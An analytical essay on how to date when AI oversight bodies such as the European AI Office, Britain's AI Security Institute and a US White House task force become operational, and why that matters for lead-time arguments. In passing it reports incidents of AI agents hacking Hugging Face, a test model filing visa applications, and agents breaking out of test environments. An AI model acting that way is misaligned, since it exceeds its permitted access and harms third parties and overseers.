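# When does an AI governance institution count as operational?

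## Why the date an institution starts work matters

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. It does so under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which takes effect in phases. Several governments have set up bodies to watch over advanced AI since 2023, and the dates in the AI Office's history are unusually well documented. Even so, published accounts give four different dates for when it started work, and the first and last are almost two and a half years apart.

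### Four dates for one office

The earliest start date given for the European AI Office is 21 February 2024. The Decoder's news story *EU AI law gains momentum* describes the office as getting "up and running" then, while *The EU AI Office is established*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls it "formally established". On that day, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took legal effect. The decision created the office inside an existing department, gave it a list of tasks and staffed it with officials who already worked there. The Commission brought the decision into force before the AI Act had passed so that preparation could begin early.

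The next date is 16 June 2024, when the office "begins work", according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Commission's press release, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, described what would happen that day as "organisational changes". Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, described a restructuring of an existing unit, with some 80 of 140 posts still to fill. The law firm Akin Gump nevertheless wrote in *EU Opens AI Office to Support Implementation of the AI Act* (2024) that the office "opened with a team of 140 professionals". That was almost certainly the planned size and not the headcount, since a year later *The European AI Office* (2025), on the EU portal data.europa.eu, put the team at "more than 100 experts".

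The office "officially became operational" on 2 August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by lawyers at DLA Piper. Until then the office had rested on the Commission's decision alone. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance provisions* records that the Act's own chapter on the office also applied from that day. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models began at the same time, but the power to fine those makers did not. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act's list of starting dates, expressly excludes the article on such fines. The DLA Piper blog notes this delay, but others missed it, and *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, corrects the "widely reported" view that investigatory powers applied in full from that date.

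The last date is 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office could engage informally with companies before this date and can compel them after it. The next day, the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement had begun. But on a help page, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it wrote, "In one important way, nothing changes in August", because the office had held technical discussions with model makers since 2025 and meant to continue them. So 2 August 2026 is when the office acquired its powers, not necessarily when it first used one.

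Apart from Akin Gump's headcount, each of these accounts is right about something: a legal founding, an internal reorganisation, a footing in statute or a set of powers. The AI Office is hard to date partly because it is not a separate agency. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act defines it as a function of the Commission. Officials in the same department were handling AI policy before that function had a name, so the office never had an opening day in the ordinary sense.

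### The lead-time argument

None of this would matter much if the dates only went into chronologies. They also go into an argument about when governments should begin. Lead time is the time from a stated starting point to a stated endpoint, and the lead-time argument says that because preparation takes long, it must begin before a danger exists. In steps:

1. A danger from AI may arrive by some date, *D*.
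2. Keeping that danger in check will take an institution that can do a particular job.
3. Such an institution takes some length of time, *L*, to get from its starting point to the point where it is built.
4. So the building must start by *D* − *L*.
5. If *D* − *L* is close, or already past, the building must start now, even though the danger is not here yet.

The meaning of "built" matters at step 3, because the natural source for a value of *L* is the history of a similar body. The AI Office's history could give very different values, depending on which dates are used. Four weeks passed between the Commission's decision of January 2024 and the day it took effect, but more than five years passed between the proposal of the AI Act and the start of the enforcement powers. If a danger is expected at the start of 2030, the first figure implies that governments should begin in December 2029, and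 the second implies that they should have begun in the autumn of 2024.

The four-week figure measures only the time between signing a document and its taking effect, so few people would defend it. The five-year figure may not be right either, because it includes more than two and a half years of negotiation over the text of a law, followed by a delay that legislators wrote into that law. A government in a hurry might shorten both the negotiation and the delay.

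The job in step 2 should determine the endpoint. If the job is to find out whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the institution is ready once it can test such models competently. If the job is to keep that model off the market, the institution also needs the legal power to do so, which makes the lead time longer. The argument fails if step 3 uses the lead time for a different job from the one in step 2. An endpoint set too early understates how urgent preparation is, and one set too late overstates it. A one-year error in *L* moves the deadline as far as a one-year error in *D*, but *L* is easier to check because governments have already built some of these institutions and published the dates.

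### The pacing problem

Step 5 matters only if *L* is long compared with the time left. The usual reason to think so is the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the term to Moses in 2007 and Marchant and colleagues in 2011. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes a growing gap between rapid technological change and slower adaptation by both laws and institutions. Institutions matter here because a country can have a new law and still lack anyone able to apply it.

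The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel was nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. For example, governments adopted rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which a threshold based on training does not count. The report also says that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all. Faster legislation would not solve that problem. The word "implement", like "built", also does not specify which event ends the wait.

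*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on the future of European AI governance, and 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI development would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it in the next ten years. One respondent remarked that the AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. The paper also cites recent research that doubts the common view that technology outpaces law, because the AI Act and the EU's data protection law are technology-neutral and their duties need not change whenever the technology does. This argument has some merit, though the AI Act is not entirely neutral, since it uses a computing-power threshold of the sort that Bengio and colleagues describe. Neutral drafting also reduces only the need to revise the law, and an office still has to learn how to test each new generation of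 models.

A more serious objection to step 5 is that starting early can backfire. Governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980, when he argued that a technology is easiest to steer while its effects are still unclear and hardest once they are plain. The strength of the objection depends on what a government starts early. Detailed rules can lock in a mistake in a way that hiring people who understand the models probably does not.

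In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that this happened only days before the Commission could begin to investigate and fine model makers. Whether Europe had a working AI Office at the time depends on the date chosen, since it did by three of the four dates but not by the fourth.

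### Regulators, evaluators and advisers

The meaning of "operational" also depends on what a body is for. A regulator has legal powers over companies, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been one. Christoph describes three escalating powers: the office can demand documents from a model's maker, evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and require the maker to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. It can enforce these powers with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator is most naturally called operational when it can use its powers both in law and in practice. The legal date is exact, but it is harder to date when the office can use its powers in practice. Writing in May 2026, Christoph thought it significantly short of resources for its mandate.

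An evaluator tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. The leading example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that dates from November 2023. The institute says it has £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release, and in December 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) reported two years of testing. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on goodwill, and they think its access has been under threat. An evaluator is therefore operational when it has skilled staff and a model to test, and it can stop being operational without any change in the law if a company stops cooperating.

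Critics of the British arrangement mostly complain that nobody in Britain is doing the regulator's job, not that the institute fails at testing. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, credits the testing institute with world-class technical capacity but wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access and intervene when there is harm. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap. Someone who counts the institute as "built" may agree on every fact with someone who says Britain has built nothing that can stop a dangerous release.

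Advisory and coordinating bodies bind nobody, so they can be ready much sooner. The United Nations created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, appointed the 40 members in February 2026 and held the first meeting that March. The panel cannot set or enforce rules. It produces reports, and released the first, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Even less may be enough for a coordinating body to count as operational. In *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025), the European Commission called the AI Board, a committee of EU member states, "fully operational" on 1 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could fine a model maker.

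One body can belong to more than one of these kinds. The AI Office enforces the law, but it also coordinates the drafting of codes of practice and talks to companies informally. This is another reason an early date can be right for only part of its work.

### Seven milestones

A milestone is a datable event in the building of an institution. An endpoint is the milestone at which a given estimate stops the clock. The main candidates are:

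- **Announcement:** a government says in public that it will create the body.
- **Enactment:** a legislature or an executive adopts the legal act that creates the body or gives it its powers.
- **Entry into force:** that act becomes law, possibly before any duty in it binds anyone.
- **Staffing:** the body fills the posts that its work requires.
- **First guidance:** the body tells companies or other authorities how it expects them to follow the rules.
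- **First evaluation:** the body tests an AI model's capabilities or safeguards, or has someone do so on its behalf.
- **First enforcement:** the body uses a legal power against a particular company.

The list follows the order in which a textbook regulator would pass these points, but real bodies may follow a different order, and some never reach the end. The British institute tested models for years without a statute giving it powers over their makers. The UN panel will never enforce anything. The AI Office had officials working on AI before it had a name, and it legally existed before the AI Act passed. Its staffing comes both near the beginning and after it gained enforcement powers. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the new enforcement tasks, but that request still depended on the EU's 2027 budget when the powers arrived.

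## Announcement, enactment, entry into force and application

A government can announce a law, enact it and bring it into force without hiring anyone. Particular duties or powers in the law then take effect on one or more application dates. A transition period is the delay that legislators write into a law between its entry into force and an application date. For the EU's AI Act, the steps from announcement to application span more than seven years. In October 2026, the US president had a body working eleven days after announcing it, without legislation.

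### A task force announced in a social media post

On Sunday 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post, using his preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the task force. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They coordinate the government's work on AI and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The post changed no law, so AI companies' legal duties stayed the same.

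The Force made its first demand five days later, after Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that AI companies had to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, and that the Force's leaders called this "not optional". The leaders did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

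The Force formally adopted a charter only on 15 October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Six days earlier, it had made a demand of a whole industry. The charter started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Counted from 15 October, the window closes on 12 February 2027. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) had mentioned the 120 days before the charter existed, and a reader who counted from Trump's post would have expected the result on 1 February.

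At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar events. According to Stan, it did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, including preserving evidence and keeping tamper-proof logs. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sees these steps as the beginnings of a federal reporting system, but the practices are voluntary.

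So is the accord that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed with the White House in late September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls, within a framework of self-regulation. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

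- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

No date applies to the auditors' actual work, so a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract.

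The Force was probably operational by mid-October, by the low standard that suits a coordinating body. It had leaders, a charter and work under way, and it could get the heads of the largest AI companies to agree to dates. It had not started operating as a regulator, because it had no legal power over a company that refused to cooperate. The president can dissolve it as quickly as he announced it, and it could lapse without any decision if its members stopped meeting.

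### What a body without a statute lacks

The executive can create a body on its own authority, without legislation. The European Commission created the European AI Office this way, by a decision of January 2024. The main advantage is speed, because a government can give its own officials new tasks at once. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave one official 30 days to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities, and gave a second official 60 days to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. But the order made participation voluntary for companies. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a framework in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release.

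Working arrangements can change with even less formality. In autumn 2026, officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards began reporting informally to a White House office, at the administration's request. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), this raised concerns about the centre's independence. A statute fixing the centre's reporting line would have made this change harder.

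The executive generally cannot impose a new duty on a private company, or a fine for breaching it, unless a statute already grants that power. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The Super Intelligence Force might also rely on existing powers. For example, the FTC, whose chairman sits on the Force, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and might do so if a company advertised an audit it had never commissioned. But that power belongs to the FTC and would exist without the Force.

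The next president can also undo an executive act. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, marks Biden's order as "now defunct". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

Incident reporting shows what difference a statute makes. Seven weeks after the Force called reporting "not optional", Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that no federal law clearly required companies to report when an AI agent broke out of its test environment. Several states have incident-reporting laws. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours instead of 15 days when they take effect at the beginning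 of 2027. But all three laws define a critical incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta think that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. A company whose agent hacked another firm in October 2026 therefore faced a federal demand to report the incident that had no clear legal force, and California's law probably did not apply.

### The AI Act from proposal to application

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then adopt the same text. For the AI Act this took just over three years. The main dates are these:

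| Date | Step | What a company had to do differently the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Nothing |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives the final approval | Nothing |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Nothing |
| 2 February 2025 | The first duties apply | Stop prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and see that staff who work with AI understand it |
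| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Document any new model and publish a summary of its training data |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over model makers apply, as do most transparency duties | Answer the AI Office's formal demands or risk a fine, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |

The 2021 proposal included neither the AI Office nor the chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added both during the negotiations, and the chapter took its present shape only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An estimate that starts in April 2021 therefore includes at least a year and a half in which the office was not part of the bill. April 2021 is a fair starting point for measuring how long the EU takes to pass a major AI law, but a poor one for measuring how long it takes to build an office to supervise general-purpose models.

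Enactment made the Act much harder to undo than an announcement. Repealing or changing it requires another law, which the Commission must propose and the Parliament and Council must both approve, though the EU's highest court could also annul it. Companies still had no new duties. The Act's entry into force, twenty days after its publication in the EU's official journal, mainly fixed the dates on which the transition periods would end. Governments had to act before companies did. For example, member states had until 2 November 2024 to list the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and would gain powers to request documents under the Act.

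The Act banned a short list of practices from its first application date, in February 2025, but hardly anyone could enforce the ban yet. The chapter on penalties applied only from August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to choose the authorities that would enforce the ban. For those six months, a company that broke the rules risked at most a lawsuit from someone it had harmed. The ban probably still had some effect, because most large companies stop illegal practices before they are fined, and a product that broke the ban would have had to change soon anyway.

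### Whether the AI Office could investigate before August 2026

From 2 August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models had to comply with the Act. Makers of models already on the market had two more years. But lawyers disagreed about what the AI Office could do in the meantime if the maker of a new model ignored its duties.

On the widely reported reading, only the fines were delayed until August 2026, and the office could already demand documents and evaluate models. This reading comes from Article 113, which sets the Act's dates and lists the fines as an exception. If legislators had also wanted to delay the investigatory powers, one might expect them to have listed those too.

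The law firm Simmons & Simmons rejected this reading, and the structure of the Act supports the firm. Article 113 sets a general date of 2 August 2026 and lists the parts that apply earlier, including the chapters on general-purpose models and penalties. The fines for model makers are in the penalties chapter, so they would have applied early if the Act had not expressly excepted them. The powers to demand information, evaluate a model and order changes to it are in Chapter IX, which is not on the list, so they apply from the general date without needing an exception.

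The office could still request information during that year. The chapter that did apply requires a model's maker to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It also requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Companies had a legal duty to comply, but the office had no formal means of making them do so. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported the incident to the office, according to Fischer and Presta, who add that it remains unclear whether it had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, injury and disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Commission's view that it includes cybersecurity breaches is not binding.

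A chronology of the AI Office could put the start of its investigatory powers in August 2025 or August 2026, depending on which of the two readings it uses. August 2026 is the better date. But August 2025 is defensible for a lead-time estimate of when the office could first learn what companies were doing, because companies already had a duty to hand over documents.

### A deadline that passed without the institutions

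The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities are responsible for most of the rest of the Act. Each member state had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025 and name one of them as a single contact point for the public and other governments. According to a European Parliament briefing, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point by March 2026.

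That figure is an imperfect measure of how many regulators were working, because some governments may have chosen their authorities but been slow with the paperwork, and a government can notify a contact point that has almost no staff. But a state that has not submitted a name seven months after the deadline is unlikely to have made much progress on the harder tasks. Missing the deadline had few immediate consequences. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law, but such cases often last for years. Companies' duties did not depend on whether their governments had met their own, so a company could be bound by a rule in a country where it was unclear who would enforce it.

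In Ireland, designation involved several separate steps. In 2025 the government designated existing regulators, including the Data Protection Commission and the Central Bank. It planned a new body, the AI Office of Ireland, to coordinate them and act as the contact point. The law creating that office came only days before 2 August 2026, a year after the deadline for designation.

The new office had less to do than its founders had expected. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several large technology companies, but only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so the Irish office has no say over whether a new model is safe to release. The largest national task was to be supervising high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, but the EU postponed the duties for those systems shortly before the office was set up. That left the prohibited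 practices and the transparency duties, where the office could coordinate the Irish regulators and pass on questions and complaints. The date of the founding law marks when the office gained its legal basis, but most of the work that justified the office was still more than a year away.

### Dates that moved after enactment

The duties for high-risk systems were to be the largest part of what applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late and partly because many member states had not set up their authorities. Under its plan, the duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or on a final date if it never did. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty. The 2026 amendments delayed the duties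 for uses such as hiring and lending by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. They delayed the duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Commission's original plan would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on evidence of readiness. Under the fixed dates, the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards and national authorities exist by then, unless legislators move the dates again. The delay also complicates the use of application dates in lead-time estimates. Legislators changed this date because preparation was slow, so it isn't an independent measure of how long preparation takes. Anyone who used August 2026 as the endpoint for high-risk rules before the amendment was relying on a planned date, and December 2027 is also still only planned.

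A legal duty is easiest to postpone before it applies. Companies that have not yet changed their products have reason to ask for more time, and legislators can grant it without excusing anyone who has already broken the rules. Once the duty applies, some companies have paid to comply and stand to lose if their competitors get more time. The amendments to the AI Act had to become law before 2 August 2026 both for this reason and because the duties would otherwise have applied from that date.

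In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to enact a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law was to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before then. They could not agree on how, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the law took effect, they replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

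The 2024 law was thus enacted and had two successive effective dates, but no company ever had to obey it. A dataset that measured time to enactment would record that Colorado took just over five weeks to regulate high-risk AI, from the bill's introduction to the governor's signature. If the dataset instead measured time to the first binding duty, it would still have no end date for Colorado as of December 2026.

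## Money, leadership and staff, and formal tests of readiness

An office has no single date on which it becomes staffed, unlike a law, which has a date of adoption. Headcount rises gradually and sometimes falls, so anyone who uses staffing to mark when an institution becomes operational must decide how many people are enough and which staff to count.

### Four meanings of "staffed"

The lowest threshold is a first hire, measured by the day that person starts work. The first hire in the European AI Office's safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A first hire shows that a body has money, a post and a recruitment process that can produce a contract, but it shows little about how soon others will follow. The AI Office as a whole never had a first hire, because it began with officials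 who already worked there.

Another test is whether the institution has a director. Governments announce such appointments, so the date is easy to find, but an institution can pass this test with only one employee. When the Australian state of New South Wales appointed the first director of its Office for AI, it was still looking for 13 more people. There was no indication of when the office would be fully operational, according to iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director*.

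The date also depends on which leader one counts. The AI Office had a head from June 2024, but the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised it for having neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its set-up. The British institute, by contrast, had taken under three months to hire people with over 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. Both EU posts were still empty in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. By the end of July 2026 the office had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The office therefore worked without a lead scientific adviser for at least its first 15 months, and possibly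 for about two years.

The share of planned posts that are filled is easy to calculate, but the number of planned posts can change, and an office that sets a low target can reach 100 per cent quickly. The AI Office started with about 43 per cent of its staff, with some 80 of the 140 posts in its original plan still to fill. By 2026 it had more than 140 staff and had met that plan in full, but the plan had grown in the meantime. In autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 people and meant to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. That November, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans for another 53. A staff of 140 is 100 per cent of the original target but 88 per cent of 160.

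The most demanding threshold is having enough specialists for the body's hardest task. Measuring this requires naming the task, estimating how many people it needs and with which skills, and counting only the staff who have those skills. For the AI Office, the hardest task is probably testing the most capable models for dangers such as loss of control and defending the findings against a company with far more engineers. This threshold matters most to the lead-time argument because the danger in that argument usually comes from those models.

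### How many people the AI Office has

The published counts of the AI Office's staff differ partly because they cover different groups of people:

| When | Whole office | People working on the AI Act or model safety |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 | – |
| Around the start of 2025 | About 85 | About 30 implementing the Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI safety unit |
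| End of July 2026 | – | 71 in the two enforcement units |

The figures for early 2025 come from Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. The Commission gave the 2026 totals in reply to another member, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The Commission added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figure of 71 is from Politis.

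About half of the office's staff enforce the Act. The European Commission lists six units, four of which deal with matters such as robotics, health, innovation policy and "AI for societal good". The other two, the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit, together make up the 71. That total is the relevant figure for judging whether the office can run a legal case, but its ability to test a model is better judged by the size of the safety unit, which has less than a third of the office's people. Even that figure probably overstates the office's testing capacity, since "most" of just over 40 could mean as few as 21 people with technical backgrounds.

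Just before the enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower count of 36 staff for the unit that evaluates models. This is almost certainly the safety unit, which the Commission had put at over 40. Some people may have left between the two counts, or the Commission may have included assistants and seconded staff whom the lower count omitted. In late September the *New York Times* put the unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). At the end of July, the compliance unit had 35 people if the safety unit had 36, or 30 if the safety unit had 41. This discrepancy matters much less than the difference between either figure and 140.

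Comparisons with Britain can go wrong in the same way. Voss wrote that Britain's institute, with over 150 staff, had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. He divided all of the institute's staff by the 30 people implementing the AI Act. Dividing by the AI Office's full staff of 85 gives a ratio of less than two. Voss had a reason to count only those 30, since the whole British institute works on advanced AI and most of the AI Office did not. But the institute's total also includes managers and administrators. In August 2025, about 90 of its roughly 250 people were technical, according to Transformer. The best comparison is probably between those 90 and the technical part of the AI Office's safety unit, which gives a ratio of at least two and perhaps more than four.

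### From a budget line to a working official

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Commission had not hired them. Their jobs are probably the 38 posts that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, and they roughly match the "approximately 40" jobs in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). That notice offers the jobs "over the year 2027" and lets the Commission postpone or cancel recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. Candidates had until 8 September to express interest.

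The Commission is recruiting technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so not all the new staff will be evaluators. The notice does not give the number of posts for each role. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027, but Voss thought they would need at least 200.

Money is therefore a milestone of its own, and it comes before staff. The AI Office's initial funding was €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the British institute began. But more money would not have solved all of its hiring problems. Transformer lists several others:

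- The Commission's pay scales are rigid. Recent postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at top AI companies can earn seven figures.
- Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.
- Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute can take people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

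An office can also lose staff after it has met a threshold. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025. The contracts offered for 2027 last one year at first and six at most, so by 2033 the office will have to replace any of those recruits who have not moved to another kind of post there.

### Three official tests of readiness

Other parts of government have had to define readiness in writing, usually because control of money or equipment depended on it.

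The US military declares readiness in two stages. DAU's *IOC/FOC*, a guide from the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, defines them for new equipment. A system reaches initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can "employ and maintain it". It reaches full operational capability when all of those units have it and can do the same. If ten squadrons are due to get a new aircraft, delivering it to the first squadron does not meet even the initial standard, because that squadron must also be able to fly and repair it. During development, officials write a document that sets out what the system must be able to do and specifies details such as how many units count as "some". Setting these details early makes it harder to choose a flattering definition afterwards, but officials can update the document, so a late programme may still get an easier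 test.

The EU developed a different test when it had to allocate staff posts. In 2013 the European Commission wanted to cut staff at the EU's 32 decentralised agencies by 5 per cent while allowing the newer ones to grow. Its *Programming of human and financial resources for decentralised agencies 2014-2020* (2013) sorted the agencies into three groups: "start-up phase" agencies, which were recent and not yet stable; "cruising speed" agencies, which were well established and had stable tasks; and "new tasks" agencies, which had some stable work and some that was new or changed. Every agency gave up 1 per cent of its posts a year to a common pool that the start-up and new-tasks agencies could draw on.

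One agency could be in two groups at once. The European Chemicals Agency was at cruising speed for its main work on chemicals but in its start-up phase for biocides, which it had only just taken on. An agency could also leave its start-up phase without reaching cruising speed. The Commission expected the European Banking Authority to leave start-up in 2014 but not to reach cruising speed until 2019, because new laws kept adding to its work. AI bodies are in a similar position, since their work changes whenever the technology does. If the AI Office were an agency, it would be in the group with new tasks, and it might stay there for as long as AI keeps improving.

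The sorting is a weak test of competence, though. An agency with stable tasks and a stable budget counts as being at cruising speed even if it does its job badly. The categories also followed a schedule, and the plan classed no agencies as start-ups from 2016 onwards, whatever state the agencies were in by then.

A third test is whether the institution controls its own budget. EU founding laws commonly put the Commission in charge of a new agency until the agency can manage its own money. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024), which created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), made the Commission responsible for setting up the authority and for its initial operation until a fixed date, 31 December 2025. But it allowed an interim director from the Commission to stay until the authority "has the capacity to implement its own budget" and its permanent director had taken over. The relevant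 article does not specify who judges whether the authority has that capacity.

Implementing a budget means signing contracts, paying salaries and accounting for the money. This is a useful early milestone because an agency that cannot do these things needs help to hire anyone, but it does not show whether the staff can recognise money laundering. Neither EU test formally applies to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate budget to take over.

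### The Anti-Money Laundering Authority

AMLA, a new EU supervisor of large international companies, is a closer match for the AI Office than a fighter squadron is. The Commission proposed it in July 2021, and the Council adopted the law on 30 May 2024. AMLA's published schedule dates its legal existence to 26 June 2024 and the start of its operations to summer 2025. Its first chair took office in February 2025, and it appointed its executive director only that summer. It expects to be "fully operational" in 2028, when it starts supervising 40 financial firms directly.

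On 1 July 2025, the law firm A&L Goodbody wrote in *The EU’s new Anti-Money Laundering Authority* (2025) that AMLA "became operational today" and that its full legal powers would come two years later. The word "operational" was reasonable, because most of the founding regulation applied from that day and AMLA could draft technical rules and coordinate national authorities. But it could not yet supervise banks. In AMLA's case, "operational" and "fully operational" are about two and a half years apart.

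Total headcount can hide a lack of staff for an institution's most important work. By the end of 2025 AMLA had met its target of hiring 120 people out of an eventual 432, the Cyprus Mail reported. That is 28 per cent of the total, but the plan for that date included no one for direct supervision, AMLA's main new job and its hardest task. The European Commission's *AMLA’s additional budget needs pursuant to political agreement* (2024) scheduled the first 50 of 200 supervisors for 2026 and the other 150 for 2027. Most of the early hires were to write rules, support national investigators or run the agency.

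In its paper, the Commission estimated the number of supervisors from the expected workload. It used the European Central Bank's supervision of large banks as a model, in which a team averages 11 people, about 4.5 of them from the central bank and the rest from national authorities. At 4.5 people per firm, supervising up to 20 firms would take 90 people, which the Commission rounded to 100. Legislators then raised the number of firms to 40, so the Commission doubled its estimate to 200. It planned to hire them before supervision began, so that they could choose the firms, write procedures and train. The Commission expected supervision to start only in 2028 because the detailed rules would take about three years from adoption and selecting the firms would take up to another year.

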